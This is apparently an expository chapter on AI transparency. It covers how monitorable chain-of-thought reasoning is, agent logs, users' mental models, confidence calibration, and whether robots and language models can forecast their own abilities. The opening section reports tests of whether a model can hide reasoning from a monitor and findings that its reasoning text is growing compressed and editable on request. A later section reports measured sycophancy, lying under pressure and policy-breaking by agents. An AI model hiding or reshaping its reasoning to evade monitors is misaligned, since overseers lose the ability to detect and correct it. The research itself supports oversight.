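OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing. Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers could generally understand it, but they found more unclear phrases and expected context to explain only some of them. They studied single exchanges, but saw early signs that the text becomes less readable late in long tasks. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning text in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. If a model can change its reasoning text on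 request, the text is weaker evidence of how it reasons.

Reinforcement learning is a likely cause of the compression, because long text takes time and money and the score depends on the answer, but this evidence does not prove it. The trend is also not uniform. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than that of earlier models but still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

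Developers have said for some time that they want to keep reasoning text usable. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the signatories of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls the ability to monitor reasoning text "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Guan and colleagues also warned that different training methods, or simply larger models, might destroy this ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving it "a core goal of the research program".

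OpenAI released Astra on the day it published that statement, despite the decline it had measured. It justified the release by saying that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. OpenAI adds that it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also studying alternatives, including monitors that read activations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year reasoning text will very probably no longer serve its present purpose.

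### When a task cannot be done without the text

A more hopeful view is that reasoning text may be a good guide to how models do difficult work, even if it is a poor guide to their easy decisions. If a problem takes more steps than a model can perform internally, the model can reach the answer only by writing out intermediate results, so the text must carry real information.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide its reasoning by asking it to solve mathematics problems secretly during a programming job. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A second model that read the complete record detected this work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide reasoning of this complexity.

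But the set of tasks that need no text is growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any steps, expressing difficulty as a length of time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra's figure, the newer one, may be too high if similar problems were in the training data. Some research models reason in continuous internal states instead of words. Davies and Bearman know of no leading model confirmed to work this way, but they say companies may have a competitive reason to adopt the design.

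Even if a model needs its reasoning text to compute an answer, the text may not describe that computation, and parts of it may not affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted individual steps and found that those after roughly the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning had no influence on the answer.

A long calculation may have to appear in the text, but a preference that changes a decision usually requires no calculation. The assistant needs to write down running totals to work out an applicant's income, but a postcode can affect its decision without any written steps, just as the models in the hint tests did not need many steps to follow a professor's hint. The argument therefore supports trusting the text about how the assistant added up the invoices, but gives little reason to trust its explanation of why a borderline applicant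 failed. The engineer can test whether the postcode mattered by changing it and running the application again.

### Agents and records of their actions

So far the assistant has only read applications and drafted decisions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses this feedback to adapt what it does. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and returns the results to the model in a loop. If the bank let its assistant query credit registers, write to employers and request missing documents, a single application could involve dozens of steps.

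The harness can record every step, including which tool the model called, the input and the result. Ordinary software writes this record, so its accuracy does not depend on the model's account of what it did. The record might show that the assistant queried the credit register twice and never opened the second payslip, but not whether it overlooked the payslip or judged it irrelevant.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the reasoning text did substantially better than those with access only to actions and outputs. The company expects actions alone to be enough for recognising highly destructive behaviour, but they do little to distinguish a harmless mistake from a deliberate choice when both would leave the same record. The two sources are most useful together because the action record can show that a statement in the reasoning text is false, such as a claim to have read both payslips,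 and the text can suggest a reason for a puzzling action.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, has a companion report on agents that distinguishes two requirements. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during its work and afterwards. Legibility means that people can understand the agent's planning logic, choice of tools and intermediate steps, which should be explained in terms that suit each party, including the business that deploys the agent, its operators, its users and outsiders affected by its decisions.

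A complete, tamper-proof log of 4,000 lines would make the bank's refusal auditable, but the applicant could do nothing with it. The applicant would need a legible one-page account, which nobody could verify without the log. The companion report advises developers to build displays that combine a summary of the plan, the record of tool calls and signs of whether the agent kept to the rules. Businesses should decide which important decisions the agent flags as it makes them, because users cannot reasonably watch every step. Such a display is only as faithful as its sources, so users should trust the parts drawn from reasoning text less than those drawn from the log.

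### Full logs for builders, summaries for users

People who build agents tend to want different records for themselves and for their users. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems in which several language-model agents work together. Eight had technical jobs, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer.

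The builders wanted to see as much as possible for their own work. One wanted to know what information an agent had at each decision, because errors could enter there. Another said that to explain a failure, a log must record what information the agents fetched, how they picked a tool, their reasons for both, and what passed between them. This last item is essential when there are several agents, because one agent's mistake can become another's input.

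Some participants preferred to give users summaries of what the system is for, how it works, and its strengths and weaknesses. Two stressed that users also need to know what the system cannot do, which product descriptions rarely mention. Others wanted to show users the agents at work, either as a scrollable group chat or as a diagram of the process. One thought it was too early to offer users much transparency and that developers should come first.

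The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One participant thought that transparency was crucial to long-term trust, but said that prospective customers first want proof that the system works and ask about transparency only once they rely on it. Another said that developers also usually think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late, because they can't reconstruct a decision if the system didn't log it.

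Naik and colleagues recorded the opinions of builders at one company, but did not test whether people understood a system better from a summary or from a log. The builders preferred summaries, which makes sense because few clerks would read thousands of lines. But a summary can leave out the one line that matters, as happened in Treutlein and colleagues' audit exercise. Summaries can also be missing. When the UK AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning never arrived.

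One participant suggested step-by-step traces that let both developers and users jump to a particular point in the agents' conversation. The bank could use the same idea to connect its two kinds of record, by showing the clerk a short summary of the refusal with each statement linked to the relevant log entries. If the summary mentioned two payslips, the clerk could follow the link and find that the assistant had opened only one.

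## What users expect of a system and how well they predict it

The clerk will follow that link only if something makes them doubt the summary. Few users have time to check every statement, so they must judge which ones are worth checking. They base that judgement on a mental model, their picture of what the system does and when it fails.

### How a mental model forms

People build mental models of a system by using it, and what they already know and expect shapes those models, as Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) explain in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal. A mental model does not have to describe how the system works, but a mistake in it can cause harm. In the proposal's example, a programmer believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should skip. If the agent does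 read them, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company.

Users usually form their first impressions of a system from a few tries. Suppose the clerk gives the bank's assistant five typed applications and it reads all five correctly. Even if those five were a random sample of typed forms, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. It also gives no information about handwritten forms. Users are also influenced by how the answers are worded. A person who answers at length and without hesitation often knows the subject, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

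People fill the remaining gaps by analogy with human ability. People who can do hard tasks can usually do easier ones, so a clerk who sees the assistant explain mortgage law may assume it can also count the signatures on a contract. But the errors of language models do not follow the human order of difficulty, as Kelly and colleagues showed with visual questions, so the assistant may explain the law well and still miscount the signatures. The same analogy can lead the clerk to underestimate the assistant, if he notices the miscount and stops asking it about the law.

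Practice can improve a mental model, though not for everyone. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested 45 people on a system that translated French recordings into English. For each of 16 passages, a separate program answered a question using only the English text. Participants could first replace any sentence with a correct translation, but each replacement lowered their score. The best strategy was to replace only the sentence whose error would lead to a wrong answer, so a high score required knowing where the system failed.

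People with intermediate or fluent French improved their scores during the session. Those with basic French made little or no progress and tended to replace more sentences to be safe. Participants readily learned to notice incomplete or unnatural English, and errors caused by noisy recordings or similar-sounding words. They found it hardest to learn that the system did worse on sport than on science. Users of a language model may learn more slowly than these participants, because its errors are seldom written in broken English.

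### Confidence in a model's answers

A language model's confidence can indicate fairly well which of its answers are right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach users. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

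The table compares the two using the measures of calibration and discrimination introduced earlier. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error of people, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error of people, wording matched to confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
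| Discrimination of the model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination of people, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination of people, wording matched to confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also thought the models were right more often than they were. The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a wider sample of trivia, so a participant who expected similar accuracy on this set would have been overconfident. But the choice of questions would not explain why people had such trouble telling which answers were wrong.

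Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and its wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People were most confident in long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, less confident in short ones, and least confident in a bare statement of about nine words. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference too small to matter.

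People did respond sensibly to the wording, so matching it to the model's confidence might help. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" when its confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. They did this with existing ratings, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both measures improved for all three models. The researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to get the best result from the same data, which somewhat overstates the benefit. For GPT-3.5, though, the average result across all the boundaries they tried was still better than with the usual explanations.

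Matched wording did not help people answer the questions themselves. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers and agreed with the model 82% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. A clerk who cannot correct a doubtful reading can still pass the application to a colleague, so a warning is more useful where staff have that option.

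These models came out between 2022 and 2024. Current ones make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind, so the exact figures should not be applied to them. Better models do not necessarily make the user's task easier, because someone who rarely sees an error has few chances to learn what one looks like. Later experiments tested translation and writing instead, so they do not show whether the gap in the table has narrowed.

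### Algorithms that people can predict

Some complex systems are easy to predict. Most people could guess whether a language model would classify a post as political, although nobody could follow its calculations. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

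- Available: the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking posts by likes meets this condition, but ranking them by their share of commas does not.
- Compact: people can treat it as a single idea. An algorithm that puts the best-written posts first if they have many likes, and the worst-written first if they have few, fails this condition.
- Aligned: the algorithm applies the idea as the person would. Ranking by likes with random errors added to the counts fails this condition.

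The researchers tested this on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from X. Each participant studied a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Participants were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it did not. They were right 79.6% of the time on the least predictable algorithm that met all three, and 61.6% on the most predictable of the others. Computational complexity mattered little. Participants did well on a ranking by writing quality, as judged by a large language model, and badly on a simple count of words such as "I" and "we".

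Most participants did not work out what their algorithm did. Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of people whose algorithm met all three conditions reached a correct or nearly correct mental model, but their own count, 125 of about 250, gives 50%. Among people with other algorithms, 8 of about 1,000 did. People who found exactly the right idea then predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, so the difficulty lay in finding it. Many participants looked first at the numbers displayed under each post. Of those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar counts, 44% believed that it used them.

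A wrong mental model sometimes gave correct predictions. One participant predicted that the algorithm would rank the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. The shorter posts in these feeds apparently happened to have the ratios that the algorithm ranked first. Such a rule would fail as soon as the posts changed, like the loan brokers' rule about recent job changes.

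The theory is partly true by definition, since anyone who has an idea must be able to predict an algorithm that applies it exactly as a person would. The more informative findings are that people could discover the idea from examples alone, and that they missed very simple rules that nobody would think of. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared posts from the top and bottom of the ranking. It concerned normal behaviour, and Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting errors often requires more knowledge of a system's internals.

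A bank that wants loan applicants to be able to predict its decisions could apply this result by basing its model on one familiar idea, such as whether income comfortably covers the repayments. This is harder for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, because no single idea covers everything the chatbot does.

### Showing users what is inside a chatbot

Many people now design chatbots themselves by writing a system prompt, and must predict what behaviour it will produce. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Participants then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty. The researchers compared these predictions with measurements of activations in the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is small and open-weight.

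To measure empathy, the researchers had the model respond to the same situations under warm and under cold instructions. They subtracted the average activations of the cold responses from those of the warm ones, which gave a direction *b* in activation space. The score of a new prompt is the extent to which its activations *a*, taken at the last token, point in that direction:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

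They rescaled the scores so that the most extreme prompts they could generate marked the ends of the scale.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, truthful, funny and casual than the measurements indicated. They underestimated how sycophantic, formal and, above all, serious the chatbots would be. They also misjudged respectful and antisocial behaviour, but by less. They were better at predicting relative levels. For every trait, participants who predicted a higher level tended to get a chatbot that showed more of it.

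Some of these errors may come from the measurement. A participant's eight out of ten may not mean the same as a score of 0.8, and the researchers did not compare the scores with what the participants' chatbots wrote. They checked the scores on artificial prompts that asked for different levels of each trait. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the score for five traits, including empathy, but a little over half for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The finding that people expect too much empathy is therefore better supported than the one about honesty, which the researchers measured as the opposite of sycophancy.

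About half of the participants saw a circular chart of the scores before chatting. They rated its helpfulness 6.0 out of 7 on average, but they revised their prompts about as often as the other participants, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards, 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1, although the change in trust during the session did not clearly differ between the groups.

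All participants predicted the chatbot's traits before the chart appeared, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing the chart would have made their predictions more accurate. One participant's comment suggests that it could have. The participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the chart that the chatbot gave them little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. A chart that raises trust in such a chatbot could do harm unless users also learn to act on the chart's warnings.

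### Whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

Designers often hope that users who understand a system will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw how the model weighted the features, while others saw only its predictions.

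People who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output better, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Those who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. An explanation can therefore pass the forward simulation test and still make people worse at catching errors.

An experiment with a language model had a similar result. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer video that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the software filters them. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions to see whether people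 would correct them.

The group that learned how the assistant worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. The evidence for this is limited, because the two groups did not differ clearly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions. In an earlier pilot with eight people, errors were also less common in the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group (11%) than in those accepted by the other group (22%). A safer conclusion is that the longer explanation did not improve oversight. It described how the assistant produced text, which did not give users a reason to look for spelling mistakes.

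Han and colleagues compared two explanations that were closer to the errors. One group of 15 saw a transcript of the French speech the system had picked up. Another saw the translation with the parts containing errors highlighted, and a third had no help.

| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

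Highlighting led to the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because people replaced almost anything highlighted, including sentences whose errors did not affect the answer. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance. Whether it is a problem depends on how much a replacement costs. A hospital might pay for unnecessary translations to avoid a dangerous mistranslation. The highlighting came from a program that could compare each translation with a correct one. Real users would not have a correct translation, so highlighting in practice would be less accurate.

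The effect of the transcript depended on how well people knew French. Intermediate speakers averaged 56.7 with a transcript and 30.0 without help. Fluent speakers scored lower with it, averaging 54.2 compared with 71.0, perhaps because they read the transcript instead of listening closely. People with basic French also scored slightly lower with it. Each group had only four to six members, so the pattern needs to be tested in larger studies.

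This pattern makes sense because a transcript lets someone with some French compare what the speaker said with what the system heard, which they could not easily do by ear. Someone without French cannot make the comparison, and a fluent speaker does not need the help. Popowski and colleagues also cite research showing that the mental effort involved affects whether people verify and override an AI's mistakes.

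Explanations are therefore most likely to help when they let users check a specific output quickly, using knowledge they already have. The bank could show the relevant line of a payslip beside the income its assistant read from it, so the clerk can compare the two in seconds. A lesson on how language models predict text would not help the clerk find a misread digit. Karny and colleagues also suggest features that interrupt automatic acceptance. For example, the bank could ask the clerk to type in the income before showing the assistant's figure.

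### What users say they are missing

Users want more information than they believe they get. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. They were 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 people who work on or advise on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as sources, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators and independent audits. They also said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers then calculated

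gap = average importance on a scale of 0 to 100 − percentage who said the feature was available

The percentage leaves out people who did not know.

The average gap between the features' importance and their availability was about 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders. All three groups gave the features similar importance, so the difference came almost entirely from availability. End-users reported that 47% of the features were available on average, compared with 65% for builders. When asked directly how well current practice reflected their needs, 28% of end-users answered "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

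A gap of 35 points is a rating minus a percentage. It is useful for comparing groups, but it is not a share of anything. It also measures what people have noticed, which may differ from what a product offers. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of end-users said that privacy information was available. Smith and colleagues think that builders probably know better where to find it and how to read it. 121 respondents could not say whether independent audits existed.

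The sample limits how far these results apply. The researchers recruited 110 of the 400 participants, including many of the policymakers, through their professional networks and the rest through a paid survey platform. Of all participants, 270 lived in the United States or South Africa. Even with random sampling, the figure for the 56 policymakers would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so their 49% is not distinguishable from the builders' 53%. The end-users' 28% is clearly lower than both.

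What end-users want also depends on the task. When they imagined asking a chatbot a simple factual question, 12% put a statement of the chatbot's limits among the three most useful features. When the question was about a headache that had lasted for hours, 44% did.

Confidence indicators had one of the widest gaps in every group, at 55 points for end-users and about 30 for the others. They also have some experimental support. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the models' confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because that confidence distinguished between them reasonably well. An indicator based on poor confidence estimates would only give users another reason to trust a wrong answer.

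## Systems that model their own abilities and behaviour

A system needs a self-model (a representation of its own abilities, behaviour or structure) to produce a useful confidence indicator. A robot can also use a self-model to plan a movement or to detect that it has lost a part. The bank's assistant could use one to decline an application it would probably misread, or to warn the clerk about it. Robots are the easiest case, because engineers can check a robot's model of its body against the body itself.

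### Robots that work out their own shape

If engineers put a simulation of a robot and its surroundings inside the robot, it can test the consequences of an action before it moves. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* calls this generating and testing "what-if" hypotheses. Engineers usually write the simulation by hand, so it becomes wrong as soon as a leg breaks. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that inferred its own body plan from its movements. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and its program started without knowing how the parts fitted together. It worked as follows:

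1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program searches for 15 candidate body plans that would explain the recorded tilts.
3. It simulates possible new movements on all the candidates and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit the result.
5. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a way to walk forward.

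The third step saves physical trials, because a movement for which all the candidates predict the same result cannot show which of them is wrong. The program found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. The results were clearer after the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. The program's estimate of the remaining length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the two random versions. The robot then found a different gait and kept moving forward.

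The program could not compare its candidates with the real body. However, the candidates tended to disagree more when the best one was less accurate (a rank correlation of 0.43), so their disagreement gave the system a rough sign of its own error. After the damage, the program could change only the lengths of the limbs in its self-model, so it could represent a shortened leg but not a jammed motor.

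Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover cannot recover through hundreds of thousands of trials, because it might damage itself further or "fall off a cliff". Later robots need even less experimentation. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), the robot keeps walking with its normal gait while its program compares motion-sensor readings with simulations of various kinds of damage. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) uses brief video recordings to teach a robot its shape and how it moves.

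A damaged robot can also adjust its behaviour directly, without a self-model. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), methods that do this often assume that the damaged robot still moves much like the intact one, while self-models can cope with very large changes.

### Vehicles and planners that track their limits

An automated car needs to know more about itself than its shape. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, define a system's self-representation as the set of explicit internal models of its properties. From these models, the system infers its own state and assesses its possible actions. For a car, they include its shape, its dynamics and a measure of how well each of its capabilities currently works. The car may take an action only if both its surroundings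 and its own condition permit it:

admissible actions = actions the surroundings allow ∩ actions the car's condition allows

If a self-driving car's rear sensors fail, it must rule out changing lanes because it cannot check whether the next lane is empty. It can still drive straight across a junction, for which it needs to see ahead and to the sides. Nolte and colleagues argue that duplicating every component so that no single failure matters would be expensive, and that the car would still have to monitor whether it was leaving the conditions its designers had planned for. They illustrate their case with a drawn traffic scene rather than a road test.

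A person could not tell from a single confidence score why a system is likely to fail. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides machine self-confidence into five scores. Each compares some aspect of the system's decision-making with a standard that a person has set. The paper's running example is a delivery vehicle that must reach its destination in time while evading a pursuer.

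| Score | Question | What would lower it for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the user | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right goal? | Unclear instructions from the supervisor |
| Model and data | Does its model of the world match what it observes? | A coarser model of time and space |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? | Fewer simulated plans |
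| Expected outcome | Are the likely results acceptable? | An extra stop or a tighter deadline |
| Experience | What do past results on similar tasks suggest? | No earlier deliveries, or bad ones |

A supervisor can restate the instructions if the alignment score is low, or extend the deadline if the outcome score is low. Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for computing the scores for solver quality and expected outcome. They find alignment and experience harder to quantify.

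The method suits planners that have a separate goal, world model and solver. A language model has no such parts to read the scores from, so researchers mostly ask it for a forecast. Research on systems that explain themselves is also at an early stage. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches were only concepts and that the field had no standard for evaluating them.

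### Whether language models can forecast their own success

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. But recalling a fact takes one step, while an agent that repairs software may take dozens, any of which can go wrong.

Language models usually overestimate their chance of success on programming tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, and only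 Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend towards improvement.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, each of which required changes to several files of a real program. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during the work and after reading the finished code, which it could not run. In one version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

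| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after reading the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after reading the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Forecasts made after the work were, if anything, worse at separating success from failure than forecasts made before it, although the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes the agent reviewing it more confident. On one task, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it could not look up the exact setting name the code needed. After reading a neat solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

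The instruction to look for bugs lowered the forecasts, which brought them closer to the true success rates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered them about equally for good and bad code, so a simple statistical correction would have improved them more. But such a correction cannot improve discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate good code from bad. With discrimination at 0.58, most of the corrected forecasts would have to be fairly close to the average success rate of 35%.

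The two studies found different changes in confidence during the work. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, though most of the OpenAI models became better at recognising failure. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, the average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell on successful and failed tasks alike. The studies used different tasks, models and ways of asking, so a rising or falling forecast does not mean the same thing in every setting.

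More capable models can still overestimate what they can do. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues removed those that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled 9. Its forecasts would have had a lower average squared error if it had given every conjecture a 50% chance.

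It is impressive that a model settled nine open conjectures. Its forecasts also ranked the problems usefully, with a discrimination of 0.71, though nine successes are too few to estimate this figure precisely. The way the model picked the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. It kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favoured problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its forecasts might be more accurate for a list that someone else had compiled.

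An agent may also rank tasks well by recognising which are hard, without noticing when an attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests these abilities separately by running small agents several times on each of a set of simulated household tasks. Over all steps, the agents' confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones with a discrimination of 0.74 to 0.88, but separated successful from failed attempts at the same task at only about 0.65. Counting the steps the agent had taken did slightly better, at 0.68 to 0.75. A bank that wants a warning about one particular application needs an agent that can tell when an attempt is going wrong, which these agents did poorly.

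### Whether a model can predict its own behaviour

An assistant might correctly predict that it will refuse applicants who have been in their jobs for less than six months, but an outsider who had read enough of its decisions could predict the same thing. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has more information about itself than an outsider could learn. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples of it. Later studies have adapted this comparison.

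The first model did better than the second, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access, meaning access to facts about itself that an observer lacks. If the second model had done equally well, the record of past behaviour would have been enough to explain the first model's success. But the two models differ in their training and abilities, so the first may have done better simply because the second is a worse stand-in for it than it is for itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) made a similar comparison without extra training and found that models, on average, estimated their own outputs better than other models did.

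Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied a wider range of behaviour and reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine evaluations that covered sycophancy, bias, lying under pressure and other behaviour. For sycophancy, they measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, in each school or university subject, and asked the model to predict these rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

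| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
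| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when the question was about them. Each model's predictions fitted the other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a difference of 0.02. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the predictions mostly reflect a theory of how AI assistants behave, plus a bias in the model's own favour. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any subject, but it did.

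Some of these tests could hardly have revealed self-knowledge, because nearly all models find the same subjects hard and an accurate theory of models in general is enough to predict their scores. Behaviour varied most between models in two tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. In those tests, models predicted themselves better than they predicted agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 compared with −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour about as well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21.

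This result may differ from the more favourable ones because the tasks differ. A model can perhaps predict its output for a short prompt by carrying out part of the computation that would produce it. It cannot use this method to predict how often it will break a rule over hundreds of long conversations, which is the kind of forecast a bank would want before deploying an assistant.

### Describing tendencies acquired in training

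Training can give a model a tendency that no sentence in the training data describes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to have particular traits, asked them about those traits, and concluded that models are aware of behaviour they have learned. But a model's correct description of itself could still be a guess; for example, a model that has learned to be cautious may call itself cautious because most AI assistants are.

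Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made guessing useless by assigning preferences at random. In their design, a model learns to choose on behalf of an invented character, for example between two washing machines that differ in five attributes such as noise and price. Each attribute has a hidden random weight. The character prefers the machine with the higher total:

U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

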